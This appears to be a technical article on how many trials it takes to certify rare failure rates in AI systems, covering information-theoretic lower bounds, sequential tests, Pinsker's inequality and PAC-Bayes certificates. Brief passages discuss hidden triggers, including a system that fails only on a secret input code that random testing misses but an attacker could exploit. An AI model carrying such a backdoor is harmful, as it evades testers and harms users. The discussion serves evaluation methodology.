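A tester who may stop at any time can avoid collecting more evidence than necessary. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratio and stops when it reaches an upper or lower limit. With failure rates of $p/2$ and $p$ and a target of 1 in 10,000, each clean trial adds 0.00005 nats and each failure subtracts 0.69. The test certifies the system when the total reaches 2.94 and refuses it at about −2.6. It therefore certifies a system with no failures after about 58,900 trials, and each failure adds about 13,900 trials.

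Extending a fixed-size test after a failure raises the false-certification probability, but Wald's test allows for every possible stopping time from the start. It certifies a system only when the record is at least 19 times as likely under the good system as under the bad one, so the bad system's chance of being certified is at most a nineteenth of the good system's, no matter when the test stops.

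The good system needs about 173,000 trials on average and the bad one about 140,000, compared with 314,000 for the fixed-size test. Even at the failure rate that requires the most trials on average, about $0.72p$, the average is only about 250,000, although single runs can last much longer.

Could some other stopping rule do better? The two-point argument still applies, with the number of trials $N$ now random. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments (2024)* proves the step that is needed, a chain rule for tests that stop at a random time. The trick is to imagine that the test carries on forever but that every result after the stop is blank. Blanks are the same for both systems and add no divergence, so the total is the average number of trials times the divergence of one. *Explore First, Exploit Next (2016)*, a paper on sequential decision problems, combines the chain rule with data processing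 in an inequality that covers any verdict, including a randomized one. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)},$$

where the average is over tests of the good system. This is the earlier bound with $n$ replaced by an average, and Wald's test meets it almost exactly. Every run that ends in a certificate stops at nearly the same total, so $K_{\text{pass}}$ is almost zero, and $K_{\text{refuse}}$ is small and counts for only 5% of runs. The figure of $17/p$ is therefore a real cost that a tester can attain, provided that the tester is free to stop early.

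Early stopping does nothing for the zero-failure rule. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, consider tests that stop only to certify and that are sure to certify a good system eventually. They prove that at every $\delta$, such a test needs at least

$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}}$$

trials on average, where $\mathrm{KL}_{\inf}$ is the smallest divergence between the good system and any system that the test must refuse. With yes/no trials, the closest such system fails at exactly rate $p$. For a perfect system and our four-nines target, the bound is 29,956 again, so no stopping rule can certify a perfect system sooner on average.

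The same paper measures what happens when the tester doesn't fix $p_0$ in advance and wants eventually to certify every system with a failure rate below $p$, however close. For most rates on the way to $p$, the average number of trials must then be at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\ln\ln\frac1K,\qquad K=\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p).$$

The double logarithm arises because such a test must be able to certify on many time scales, short for systems far below the limit and very long for systems close to it. On each scale, a system exactly at the limit has some chance of being wrongly certified, and these chances together must not exceed $\delta$. The double logarithm grows very slowly: at a target of 1 in 10,000, it is 2.7 for a system at $0.9p$ and 2.9 for one at $0.99p$. The theorem's constant factor is loose, so the theorem shows how the required number of trials grows, but not how many to plan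 for.

### Choosing each query from earlier answers

Testers of language models often choose the next prompt based on the last answer. Jie Wang (2026), in *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability*, proves a lower bound for this case. A stochastic oracle is any system that draws its answer to each query from a distribution that depends only on the query. The tester may use the whole conversation so far to choose a query, decide when to stop and reach a verdict.

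The proof starts from the probability of the complete transcript, which is a product of two kinds of factor. Some are the probabilities that the tester chooses each query, and the others are the probabilities of the answers. The tester follows the same strategy whichever system is on the other end, so the first kind cancels in the likelihood ratio and only the answers supply evidence. Suppose that no query supplies more than $I_{\max}$ nats on average. If both errors are at most $\varepsilon$, the chain rule and data processing then give

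$$\mathbb{E}[N]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}.$$

The bound depends on the size of $I_{\max}$. If each system fails equally often on every query, $I_{\max}$ is $\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)$ and choosing queries cleverly gains nothing. Now suppose the bad system's failures all fall in one recognizable hundredth of the inputs, where it fails at rate $100p$. A tester who sends only those inputs collects about 100 times as much evidence per query, so 299 clean answers can give as much assurance as 29,956 would without this targeting. A bad system might even always fail on one particular input on which a good system never fails. Then $I_{\max}$ is infinite and the bound rules nothing out, which is correct because a tester who knew the input would need only one query. Hidden triggers are hard to find because the tester doesn't know which input to send.

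Choosing queries adaptively doesn't help in the worst case if the tester doesn't know where failures are likely to occur. To prove this, let the good system never fail, and let the bad one fail with probability $p$ on every query and otherwise answer exactly as the good one does. Every prompt is then equally informative, and the full text of the answers adds no information beyond the yes/no scores. A tester who wants to certify with far fewer than $3/p$ queries therefore has to assume something about where failures occur, and the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption.

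Jie Wang also constructs a version of Wald's test and proves that the average number of queries it needs matches the lower bound as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The match is looser at ordinary error levels. With $\varepsilon=5\%$ and our rates of $p/2$ and $p$, the test is guaranteed to need no more than about 284,000 queries on average for the good system, while the lower bound is 173,000. The difference comes from conservative thresholds and an allowance for the last result overshooting them. Wang concludes that greater confidence takes few extra queries but a finer distinction between reliability levels takes many, which fits the figures in the table above.

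The two-point argument extends to evidence that testers did not collect themselves. In Rui Wang's setting, a team has logs of conversations held by its current dialogue policy and wants to certify, from the logs alone, that a new policy would do better. Here the argument replaces the bad system with every environment that is compatible with how the logs were made but in which the new policy is no better. If $K^*$ is the smallest divergence between the true logs and those of any such environment, certification takes at least $\ln(1/\delta)/K^*$ episodes on average. A better statistical estimator cannot change $K^*$. If the logs don't show enough of what the new policy would do, $K^*$ can be zero, and then no quantity of logs is enough. In experiments on tasks that require memory, Wang's procedure stopped after a median of 1.13 to 1.43 times the lower bound, so the bound is nearly achievable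 there.

Rui Wang also calculates how much a false assumption can raise the false-certification probability. An assumption that doubles the exponent $K^*$ halves the number of episodes needed, but if it is wrong, that probability can rise from $\delta$ to about $\sqrt\delta$, or from a nominal 5% to about 22%. Similarly, under the zero-failure rule, a tester who runs half the required trials certifies a system at the target failure rate $p$ with probability $(1-p)^{n/2}=\sqrt\delta$.

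### When the two permitted errors differ

A lower bound alone leaves open whether some test achieves it. For fixed-size tests, the squared Hellinger distance settles the question up to constant factors. It is

$$h^2(P,Q)=1-\sum_x\sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)},$$

and, unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and never infinite. It also handles repeated trials easily, because $1-h^2$ for $n$ trials is the $n$th power of its value for one. When both permitted errors equal $\delta$, the sample complexity lies within constant factors of $\ln(1/\delta)/h^2$.

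The constants matter when the number of tests is limited. For a perfect system against one that fails at rate $p$, $h^2$ is about $p/2$, and the formula gives $6/p$ tests at the 5% error level, twice what the zero-failure rule needs. For failure rates of $p/2$ and $p$, $h^2$ is about $0.043p$, almost the same as the Chernoff information, and the formula gives $70/p$ tests where the exact test needs $31/p$.

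Certification usually calls for unequal error probabilities, since certifying a dangerous system is worse than sending a good one back for more work. The standard Hellinger argument then shows only that the sample complexity lies, up to constants, between $\ln(1/\text{larger error})/h^2$ and $\ln(1/\text{smaller error})/h^2$. If $\delta$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 10%, the upper end is six times the lower.

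Pensia and colleagues close this gap for all errors up to one in eight, provided that a single trial doesn't separate the two systems too easily. They translate the two limits into a bag of coins like the one described earlier, in which each kind of coin is common in proportion to how strict the limit on misjudging it is. They then replace $h^2$ with a lopsided version,

$$1-\sum_x P(x)^{1-\lambda}\,Q(x)^{\lambda},$$

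where $P$ is the distribution of the rarer coin and $\lambda$ shrinks as the bag becomes more unequal. If both limits are strict enough that the square of the larger error is below the smaller one, as with one in 10,000 and one in a million, the ordinary $h^2$ formula is correct again, with the smaller error in the logarithm.

For rare failures, the number of trials needed depends on which error has the strict limit. If the good system is perfect, the number grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\delta)$, but a stricter $\beta$ requires no extra trials because the zero-failure rule never rejects a perfect system. Much of this asymmetry remains if the good system fails at a hundredth of the target rate. The zero-failure test, with $3/p$ trials, then wrongly rejects it 3% of the time. Cutting that to about one in 20 million, with $\delta$ still at 5%, takes $9.2/p$ trials and an allowance of four failures.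 Cutting $\delta$ to one in 20 million instead, while keeping false rejections below 3%, takes about $20/p$ trials. For a four-nines target, these come to about 92,000 and 198,000 trials, respectively.

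## Where Pinsker's inequality helps and where it misleads

Many published lower bounds end with Pinsker's inequality instead of the binary KL. For any two distributions, it says that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Pinsker's inequality is convenient because KL divergence adds up over trials, while total variation distance limits how well any test can separate two systems. But the inequality is loose when failures are rare. Depending on how it is used, it can give 134 or 150 million as the number of trials needed for a four-nines certificate, when the right number is 29,956.

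### A proof with two coins

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2018), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove inequalities of this kind by reducing any two distributions to two coins. Take the event on which $P$ and $Q$ differ most, and let $a$ and $b$ be its probabilities under each. The gap between $a$ and $b$ is then the TV. If we record only whether that event happened, the data-processing inequality gives $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathrm{kl}(a,b)$, and it remains to show that

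$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b)\ge 2(a-b)^2.$$

For fixed $b$, both $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)$ and its derivative in $a$ are zero at $a=b$. The second derivative is $1/(a(1-a))$, which is at least 4 because $a(1-a)\le\tfrac14$. Integrating twice from $a=b$ gives $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)\ge 2(a-b)^2$, which is Pinsker's inequality for two Bernoulli distributions.

The second derivative of the KL divergence equals 4 only for a fair coin. For a coin that fails once in 10,000 tosses, it is about 10,000, so Pinsker's inequality greatly understates how fast evidence builds up. Each trial without a failure gives about $p$ nats of evidence for distinguishing a perfect system from one that fails at rate $p$, but the inequality guarantees only $2p^2$, which is about 5,000 times smaller when $p=1/10{,}000$.

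### Finishing a two-point argument

In the two-point argument, the good and bad systems' chances of passing must differ by at least $1-\beta-\delta$. That difference cannot exceed the TV between their complete records, which have a KL divergence of $n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)$. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$1-\beta-\delta\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac12\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \ge\ \frac{2(1-\beta-\delta)^2}{\mathrm{kl}(p_0,p)}.$$

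Scarlett (2024), in *An Introduction to Statistical Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning Part 2*, presents this as a weakened version of Le Cam's method, which uses the TV itself. How much it gives away depends on the confidence required. The main alternative is the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}}.$$

The table compares the methods when the good system is perfect and must always pass ($p_0=0$, $\beta=0$). The evidence required is then very nearly $n\cdot p$, and the last two columns show how many trials that means for a target of 99.99% reliability.

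| Method | Nats required, δ = 5% | Nats required, δ = 1 in a million | Trials, δ = 5% | Trials, δ = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 1.8 | 2.0 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 2.3 | 13.1 | 23,300 | 131,200 |
| Refined Pinsker | 2.95 | 13.8 | 29,500 | 138,100 |
| Exact argument | 3.0 | 13.8 | 29,956 | 138,149 |

At 95% confidence, Pinsker's inequality gives a lower bound that is 60% of the number of trials actually needed, which is enough to prove that this number grows in proportion to $1/p$. But if we tighten $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million, the number needed rises more than fourfold, while Pinsker's bound rises by only a tenth.

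This happens because TV cannot exceed 1, and Pinsker's upper bound on it reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2 nats. Beyond that point, the inequality cannot rule out even a test that never makes a mistake. The lower bound it gives therefore never exceeds 2 nats, or about 20,000 trials for four nines, at any confidence level. But a system failing at the target rate has a 13.5% chance of completing 20,000 trials without a failure.

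The Bretagnolle–Huber bound on TV approaches 1 but never reaches it, so the KL divergence it requires keeps growing as $\delta$ shrinks. For a perfect system against a flawed one, the exact TV between the records is $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, and the bound is loose only because it takes the square root of this quantity. The square root lowers the required KL divergence by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, however small $\delta$ is.

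The Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber upper bounds on TV cross where $\mathrm{KL}/2=1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, at about 1.59 nats. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses this threshold to choose between them. In one of its problems the divergence can be as large as $k\ln2$, so Pinsker's inequality is guaranteed to be tighter for $k=1$ or 2 but not for $k=3$. In certification, Bretagnolle–Huber gives the better lower bound on KL whenever the two permitted errors add up to less than about 10.7%. With both errors at 5%, Pinsker gives 1.62 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 1.66. The binary KL gives 2.65 and is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use either inequality when planning a test.

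Researchers have found sharper inequalities too. In a common form of Bretagnolle–Huber, the two error probabilities add up to at least $\tfrac12e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$. Gerchinovitz and colleagues raise the factor of a half to $e^{-1/e}$, about 0.69, which brings the requirement in the table to 2.6 nats at $\delta=5\%$ and 13.4 at one in a million. Sason (2018) points out in *On f-Divergences* that an older bound by Igor Vajda is slightly tighter than Bretagnolle–Huber everywhere. People still use Bretagnolle–Huber because it is simple.

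The refined Pinsker inequality in the table, due to Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger, replaces the constant 2 with a multiplier that depends on $b$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b)\ \ge\ \varphi(b)\,(a-b)^2,\qquad \varphi(b)=\frac{1}{1-2b}\,\ln\frac{1-b}{b}.$$

The multiplier is 2 at $b=1/2$ and grows like $\ln(1/b)$ as $b$ shrinks. In a two-point argument, $b$ is the bad system's chance of passing, so setting $b=\delta$ restores the dependence on confidence that the ordinary inequality loses. Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof that no larger multiplier works for every $a$, by fixing $b$ and showing that the ratio of $\mathrm{kl}(a,b)$ to $(a-b)^2$ is smallest at $a=1-b$. The inequality is exact at that point, so when the two permitted errors are equal, it gives the same value as the binary KL, which is 2.65 nats for errors of 5%.

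### Adding up before taking the square root

A more serious error is to apply Pinsker's inequality to a single trial and then add up the results. As Scarlett notes, the TV over several independent trials is at most the sum of the single-trial TVs. Adding TVs therefore gives a valid lower bound on $n$, though it can be very weak.

For a perfect system and a four-nines target, one trial has a KL divergence of about 0.0001 nats, and Pinsker's inequality bounds its TV by

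$$\sqrt{0.0001/2}\approx0.0071.$$

To reach a total of 0.95, a tester would need at least $0.95/0.0071$, or about 134 trials. Adding the KL divergences first and taking the square root once gives about 18,000. The smaller figure is a valid lower bound, but a tester who ran only that many trials would have a 98.7% chance of certifying a system that fails at exactly the target rate. It also grows as $1/\sqrt p$, which wrongly suggests that each extra nine of reliability takes only about three times as many trials.

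Here the bound is weak mainly because of the square root in Pinsker's inequality. The true TV of one trial is 0.0001, about 70 times smaller than Pinsker's bound on it, and adding the true TVs would give a reasonably good lower bound of 9,500 trials. When failure rates are close to 50%, the weakness comes from adding TVs across trials instead. Suppose one system fails 49% of the time and another 51%, and both errors must be at most 5%. The TV of one trial is 0.02, which Pinsker's inequality estimates almost exactly. Adding TVs gives a lower bound of only 45 trials, while adding KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality gives about 2,000. The best fixed-size test needs about 6,800, because random fluctuations partly cancel and the evidence builds up much more slowly than a sum of TVs suggests.

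### Problems that suit the inequality

Pinsker's inequality works well when each observation resembles a fair coin and the proof needs only a moderate chance of error. One example is learning from people's choices between two answers. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a person picks the better answer with a probability that depends on the product $s$ of their attention and the difference in quality. When $s=0$, the choice is a coin flip. Otherwise one choice supplies $s\tanh(s/2)$ nats, which is at most $s^2/2$, about which answer is better. If the chance of a wrong conclusion must be at most $\varepsilon$ either way, the paper adds up the KL divergences and applies Pinsker's inequality to obtain

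$$n\ \ge\ \frac{4(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{s^2}.$$

Halving people's attention therefore quadruples the number of choices needed. For someone who picks the better answer 52.5% of the time, $s$ is 0.1, and the bound at $\varepsilon=5\%$ is 324 choices, while a majority vote needs about 1,080. The bound is too low by only a factor of about three, and it scales correctly with attention.

Pinsker's inequality can also work well for rare events if the proof isolates them first. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) studies predictors whose worst errors matter most, using records that are often incomplete. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant would default only if it issues the loan. Mansouri measures risk as the average loss over the worst share $t$ of cases and examines how close a learning method can get to the best available predictor.

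Mansouri's proof uses a family of difficult cases in which all the losses fall in a tail that makes up a share $t$ of the population. The tail is split into $d$ equal groups. In each group the outcome is almost a coin flip, with probability either $\tfrac12+\gamma$ or $\tfrac12-\gamma$, and a good predictor has to identify which. The records include a randomly chosen share $r$ of the outcomes.

Consider two worlds that differ only in the direction of one group. A record helps to tell them apart only if it falls in that group and its outcome is revealed, which happens with probability $rt/d$. Every other record looks the same in both worlds and adds no divergence. Over $n$ records the total is therefore at most

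$$n\cdot\frac{rt}{d}\cdot16\gamma^2,$$

and Mansouri chooses $\gamma=\tfrac18\sqrt{d/(nrt)}$ to make this exactly a quarter of a nat. Pinsker's inequality then limits the TV to 0.35, so no method can reliably determine the group's direction. Averaged over the family, any method gets at least a quarter of the directions wrong, and in the worst case its expected excess tail risk is at least

$$\frac{1}{16}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\,r\,t}}.$$

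With 10,000 records, a quarter of outcomes revealed and a tail of 5%, only about 125 records on average carry any information about the tail. If the tail has five groups, the excess risk is at least 1.25 percentage points, no matter how the method uses the other 9,875 records.

The proof adds the KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality and keeps their sum small. At a quarter of a nat, Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by about 0.35, which is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber bound of 0.47. Reducing the excess risk to $\epsilon$ requires at least $d/(256\,rt\,\epsilon^2)$ records. The rarity of the tail contributes only the factor $1/t$. The factor $1/\epsilon^2$ arises because the method has to detect a small bias in the nearly fair coins inside the tail.

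Mansouri also simulated this construction with 16 groups and 54 combinations of sample size, tail share and revealed share. The excess risk of a majority vote within each group closely followed $1/\sqrt{nrt}$. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation shrank $\gamma$ at the same rate.

### Hoeffding's bound and the false cost of 1/p²

Pinsker's inequality has the opposite effect when a tester uses it to turn results into a certificate. In a lower bound it makes the number of trials too small, whereas in an upper bound on the failure rate it makes the number too large. Seldin starts from the kl inequality. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials failed, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true rate $a$ satisfies

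$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,a)\ \le\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The largest $a$ that satisfies this is an upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures, it is exactly the bound of the zero-failure rule. With failures there is no formula for the largest $a$. Replacing the binary KL with Pinsker's $2(\hat p-a)^2$ gives one that is easy to solve:

$$a\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's bound, one of the most widely used results in machine learning. To certify four nines at 95% confidence with no failures, it needs

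$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{2\times(1/10{,}000)^2}\approx150\text{ million trials},$$

To certify a failure rate below 0.01%, Hoeffding's bound requires 5,000 times as many trials as the zero-failure rule. Each extra nine of reliability multiplies the number of trials by 100 under Hoeffding's bound, compared with ten under the zero-failure rule. A tester who ran 29,956 trials without a failure and reported Hoeffding's bound would claim a failure rate below 0.7%, when the same data support a claim of 0.01%.

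Certifying that failures are rare therefore doesn't require on the order of $1/p^2$ trials. Hoeffding's bound shows that 150 million trials are enough, but the zero-failure rule shows that far fewer will do. Hoeffding's bound is loose because it allows for the largest variance a yes/no trial can have, 1/4, while a trial that fails once in 10,000 times has a variance of about 0.0001.

For some questions, the number of trials needed does grow with the inverse square of the difference between the failure rates. Telling a system that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 50.01% of the time, with both error probabilities at 5%, takes about 270 million trials. The difference between the rates is again 1 in 10,000, but it is harder to detect because the outcomes of these systems vary randomly, whereas a perfect system never fails. Pinsker's inequality adds the same kind of square-root slack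 when people use it to bound the failure rate on the deployment distribution from the rate on the test distribution.

### Repairing the upper bound

Another refinement of Pinsker's inequality, which Seldin traces to Katalin Marton among others, fixes the problem for rare failures. If $b>a$, then

$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b)\ \ge\ \frac{(b-a)^2}{2b}.$$

The two-coin proof needs only one change to show this. Between $a$ and $b$, the second derivative $1/(x(1-x))$ is at least $1/b$, which is far more than 4 when $b$ is small. Using this in the kl inequality gives a formula that is still easy to calculate:

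$$a\ \le\ \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat p\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With no failures, the first two terms vanish and the bound shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Solving the kl inequality numerically for the largest $a$ gives an even tighter bound. Bisection works because $\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,a)$ increases as $a$ moves above $\hat p$. The table shows how many trials each method needs for a four-nines certificate at 95% confidence.

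| Method | Trials with no failures | Trials with ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 29,956 | 169,600 |
| Binary KL, solved numerically | 29,956 | 198,500 |
| Marton's refinement | 59,900 | 237,300 |
| Hoeffding | 150 million | 150 million |

Seldin describes the gain from using the exact binomial instead of the binary KL as minor. Here it is about 15% with ten failures, which may be worth having if each trial is expensive. Unlike the exact binomial, the KL bound covers graded scores between 0 and 1 as well as yes/no results.

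Both refinements are called "refined Pinsker", but they are not interchangeable. With Ordentlich and Weinberger's multiplier, the upper bound would still require about 33 million clean trials, because the multiplier improves on Hoeffding only by a logarithmic factor. Using the full form of Marton's refinement in the lower bound for a perfect system would give 0.93 nats at $\delta=5\%$, about half of what the ordinary inequality gives.

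### A certificate for a system that has been tuned

All these bounds assume that the tester chose the system before seeing the results, but developers of language models often try many configurations on one set of labelled problems and report the best. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a certificate for this situation that uses the binary KL throughout. Each configuration, which they call a recipe, fixes choices such as the prompt, the number of answers to sample and the rule for voting among them.

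PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A PAC-Bayes certificate requires the developer to give each recipe a weight before seeing any data. With equal weights on $M$ recipes, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every recipe and every sample size at once:

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat p,a)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\Big(\ln M+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n\;n(n+1)}{\delta}\Big).$$

The developer may therefore pick the best recipe, and stop whenever the bound looks good enough, without invalidating the certificate. The term $\ln M$ accounts for the choice of recipe, and the factor $n(n+1)$ accounts for stopping at any time. In the general version, which also covers random mixtures of recipes, the first term becomes the KL divergence between the final choice and the initial weights.

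Li and Long tested the method with OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They compared four recipes on 659 problems, and the best one got 3.9% wrong. The method certified that this recipe's true error rate was below 10.9%, and its error rate on the remaining problems was again 3.9%. Pinsker's inequality would have given a bound of about 17% from the same evidence. Fixing the sample size in advance would have lowered the bound to 6.6%, so allowing early stopping added 4.3 percentage points. Li and Long attribute much of this gap to their simple formula and expect more elaborate ones to narrow it.

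They also calculate how many problems it takes to bring the certificate within twice the true error rate. The last column adds the number of problems that Pinsker's inequality would require under the same formula.

| True error rate | Problems needed with binary KL, 4 recipes | Problems needed with binary KL, 24 recipes | Problems needed with Pinsker, 4 recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,076 | 4,388 | 39,400 |
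| 1% | 8,917 | 9,546 | 176,000 |

Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of problems needed under the binary KL bound and more than quadruples it under Pinsker's inequality. Trying six times as many recipes increases the number needed by less than a tenth. These error rates are still far from four nines (99.99% reliability). With four recipes, the same formula would require about 371,000 trials without a failure to certify the AI assistant's target, 12 times as many as the zero-failure rule requires for a single system chosen in advance.

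Ignoring the selection can make a bound invalid. Li and Long repeatedly drew 150 problems, chose the best of 25 recipes and calculated a standard 95% upper bound (the Wilson interval) without correcting for that choice. The chosen recipe's error rate on the other problems exceeded this bound in 22.5% of draws, instead of the intended 5%. Hoeffding's bound still held in the same test, but only because its slack at low error rates was larger than the selection bias. It has little slack when the error rate is 50%, and in a simulation with 128 recipes that all had that true error rate, it held only 38.8% of the time.

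## When the number of tests really grows exponentially

Whether the number of trials needed for certification grows exponentially depends on the variable we measure it against. The zero-failure rule requires $3/p$ trials, which is linear in $1/p$ but exponential in the number of nines of reliability, since $k$ nines means $p = 10^{-k}$ and therefore $3\times10^k$ trials.

Neither formula contains the size of the system. A four-nines certificate takes 29,956 clean trials for either a pocket calculator or a language model with a trillion parameters. Size matters only when the failure rate to be ruled out shrinks as the system grows. For example, suppose a system fails exactly when its input contains one particular $N$-bit code, and each test input contains a random $N$-bit code. The failure rate is $2^{-N}$, and ruling it out takes about $3\times2^N$ clean trials.

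| Length of the code | Failure rate | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | 51 minutes |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1.05 million | 3.1 million | 36 days |
| 30 bits | 1 in 1.07 billion | 3.2 billion | 102 years |
| 40 bits | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 3.3 trillion | 104,000 years |

The number of tests grows exponentially in $N$ only because the tester wants to rule out every such code. A tester with a fixed target of 99.99% reliability can stop after 29,956 trials. Random inputs trigger a code of 14 bits or more less than once in 10,000 uses, so the certificate is correct even if the system contains one. The certificate doesn't cover an attacker who knows the code, because the attacker's inputs come from a different distribution.

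Safeguards can also make the number of tests grow exponentially. If each of $N$ independent filters stops nine failures in ten, together they cut the failure rate by a factor of $10^N$, and confirming the lower rate by testing the whole system takes $10^N$ times as many trials.

### Errors that shrink exponentially

Sometimes the exponential refers to the error probability rather than the number of tests. Under the zero-failure rule, the probability of false certification is at most $e^{-pn}$, which falls exponentially as $n$ grows, but the number of tests needed is only linear in $1/p$.

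The lower bound that Gaikwad (2025) proves in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* has this form. It concerns models that learn from people's choices between two answers, when the feedback is biased in a share $\alpha$ of situations. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in those hard situations, where the feedback leans by $\varepsilon$ in opposite directions. One comparison from a hard situation supplies $\kappa=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon)$ nats, and all the others supply nothing. If $\gamma$ is the value lost by acting on the wrong world, then after $n$ rounds of feedback the worst-case expected loss is at least

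$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa}.$$

To bring the loss down to $\eta$, a learner therefore needs at least $\ln(\gamma/4\eta)/(\alpha\kappa)$ rounds, which is linear in $1/\alpha$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1% of situations are hard, reducing the loss to a hundredth of $\gamma$ takes at least 3,970 rounds. If hard situations are ten times rarer, the minimum is ten times as large. The lower bound on the loss falls towards zero as feedback accumulates, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

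Gaikwad also presents an oracle that flags the hard situations as a way around the limit, but the learner still has to wait for such situations to turn up. In the same example, the guarantee with the oracle requires about 23,000 situations, a number also proportional to $1/\alpha$. The oracle does save human effort, since people need to compare answers in only about 230 of them.

### The exponential of a KL divergence

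KL divergence offers another way to see why rare failures take about $1/p$ trials. Let $D$ be the test distribution, and let $D_{\text{fail}}$ be the distribution we get by drawing from $D$ and keeping only the inputs on which the system fails. Every failing input is $1/p$ times as likely under $D_{\text{fail}}$ as under $D$. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore the same for all of them, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{fail}}\,\|\,D)=\ln\frac1p,\qquad e^{\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{fail}}\|D)}=\frac1p.$$

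For a four-nines target, the divergence between the failures and the test distribution is 9.2 nats, and each further nine adds 2.3. If we keep only the successes instead, the same calculation gives $-\ln(1-p)$, the evidence from one clean trial. We need fewer trials when this evidence is larger, but more when the divergence for failures is larger.

This is a special case of a theorem that Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution $P$ by drawing from another distribution $Q$ and weighting each draw $x$ by $P(x)/Q(x)$. Under a condition on the weights, it needs about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ draws. Roughly, points typical of $P$ are $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, so only about one in $e^{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ draws from $Q$ is such a point.

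For a failure rate, $P$ is $D_{\text{fail}}$. Let $w$ be the likelihood ratio $D_{\text{fail}}(x)/Q(x)$ at a randomly drawn failing input, and let $\hat p$ be the estimated failure rate. If $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat p}{p}-1\right|\ \le\ e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\big(\ln w>\mathrm{KL}+t/2\big)}.$$

In the other direction, if $n=e^{\mathrm{KL}-t}$, the chance that the estimate reaches even half the true rate is at most

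$$e^{-t/2}+2\Pr\big(\ln w\le\mathrm{KL}-t/2\big).$$

The condition is that $\ln w$ usually stays close to its average, which is the KL divergence. If $\ln w$ varies by about $s$ nats, the theorem determines the number of draws only to within a factor of roughly $e^s$ either way. In ordinary testing, $Q$ is $D$ itself and $w$ is always $1/p$, so the condition holds exactly. The constants are loose even then. With a tenth of $1/p$ trials, the theorem allows up to a 32% chance of reaching half the true rate, while the chance of seeing any failure is under 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that they did not try to find the best error bounds.

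This theorem does give sample sizes that grow exponentially with the size of a system, because KL divergence adds up over independent parts and the required sample size is roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Suppose that each run records $N$ tosses of a fair coin and we want to reweight the runs to describe a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The divergence is $0.020N$ nats, so $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 7.5 with 100 tosses per run and about 560 million with 1,000. With 1,000 tosses, $\ln w$ typically varies by six nats, so the true requirement could differ from 560 million by a factor of several hundred. People often choose the sample size from the variance of the estimate, which would suggest about $10^{17}$ runs here.

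The divergence can also grow slowly in a huge system. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the shortest paths between opposite corners of an $n\times n$ grid. A sampler builds a path by tossing a coin at every step until the path reaches an edge, and we want averages that weight all paths equally. Here $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is only about $\sqrt{\pi n}/4$. For $n=10{,}000$ there are more than $10^{6000}$ paths, but $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 44.

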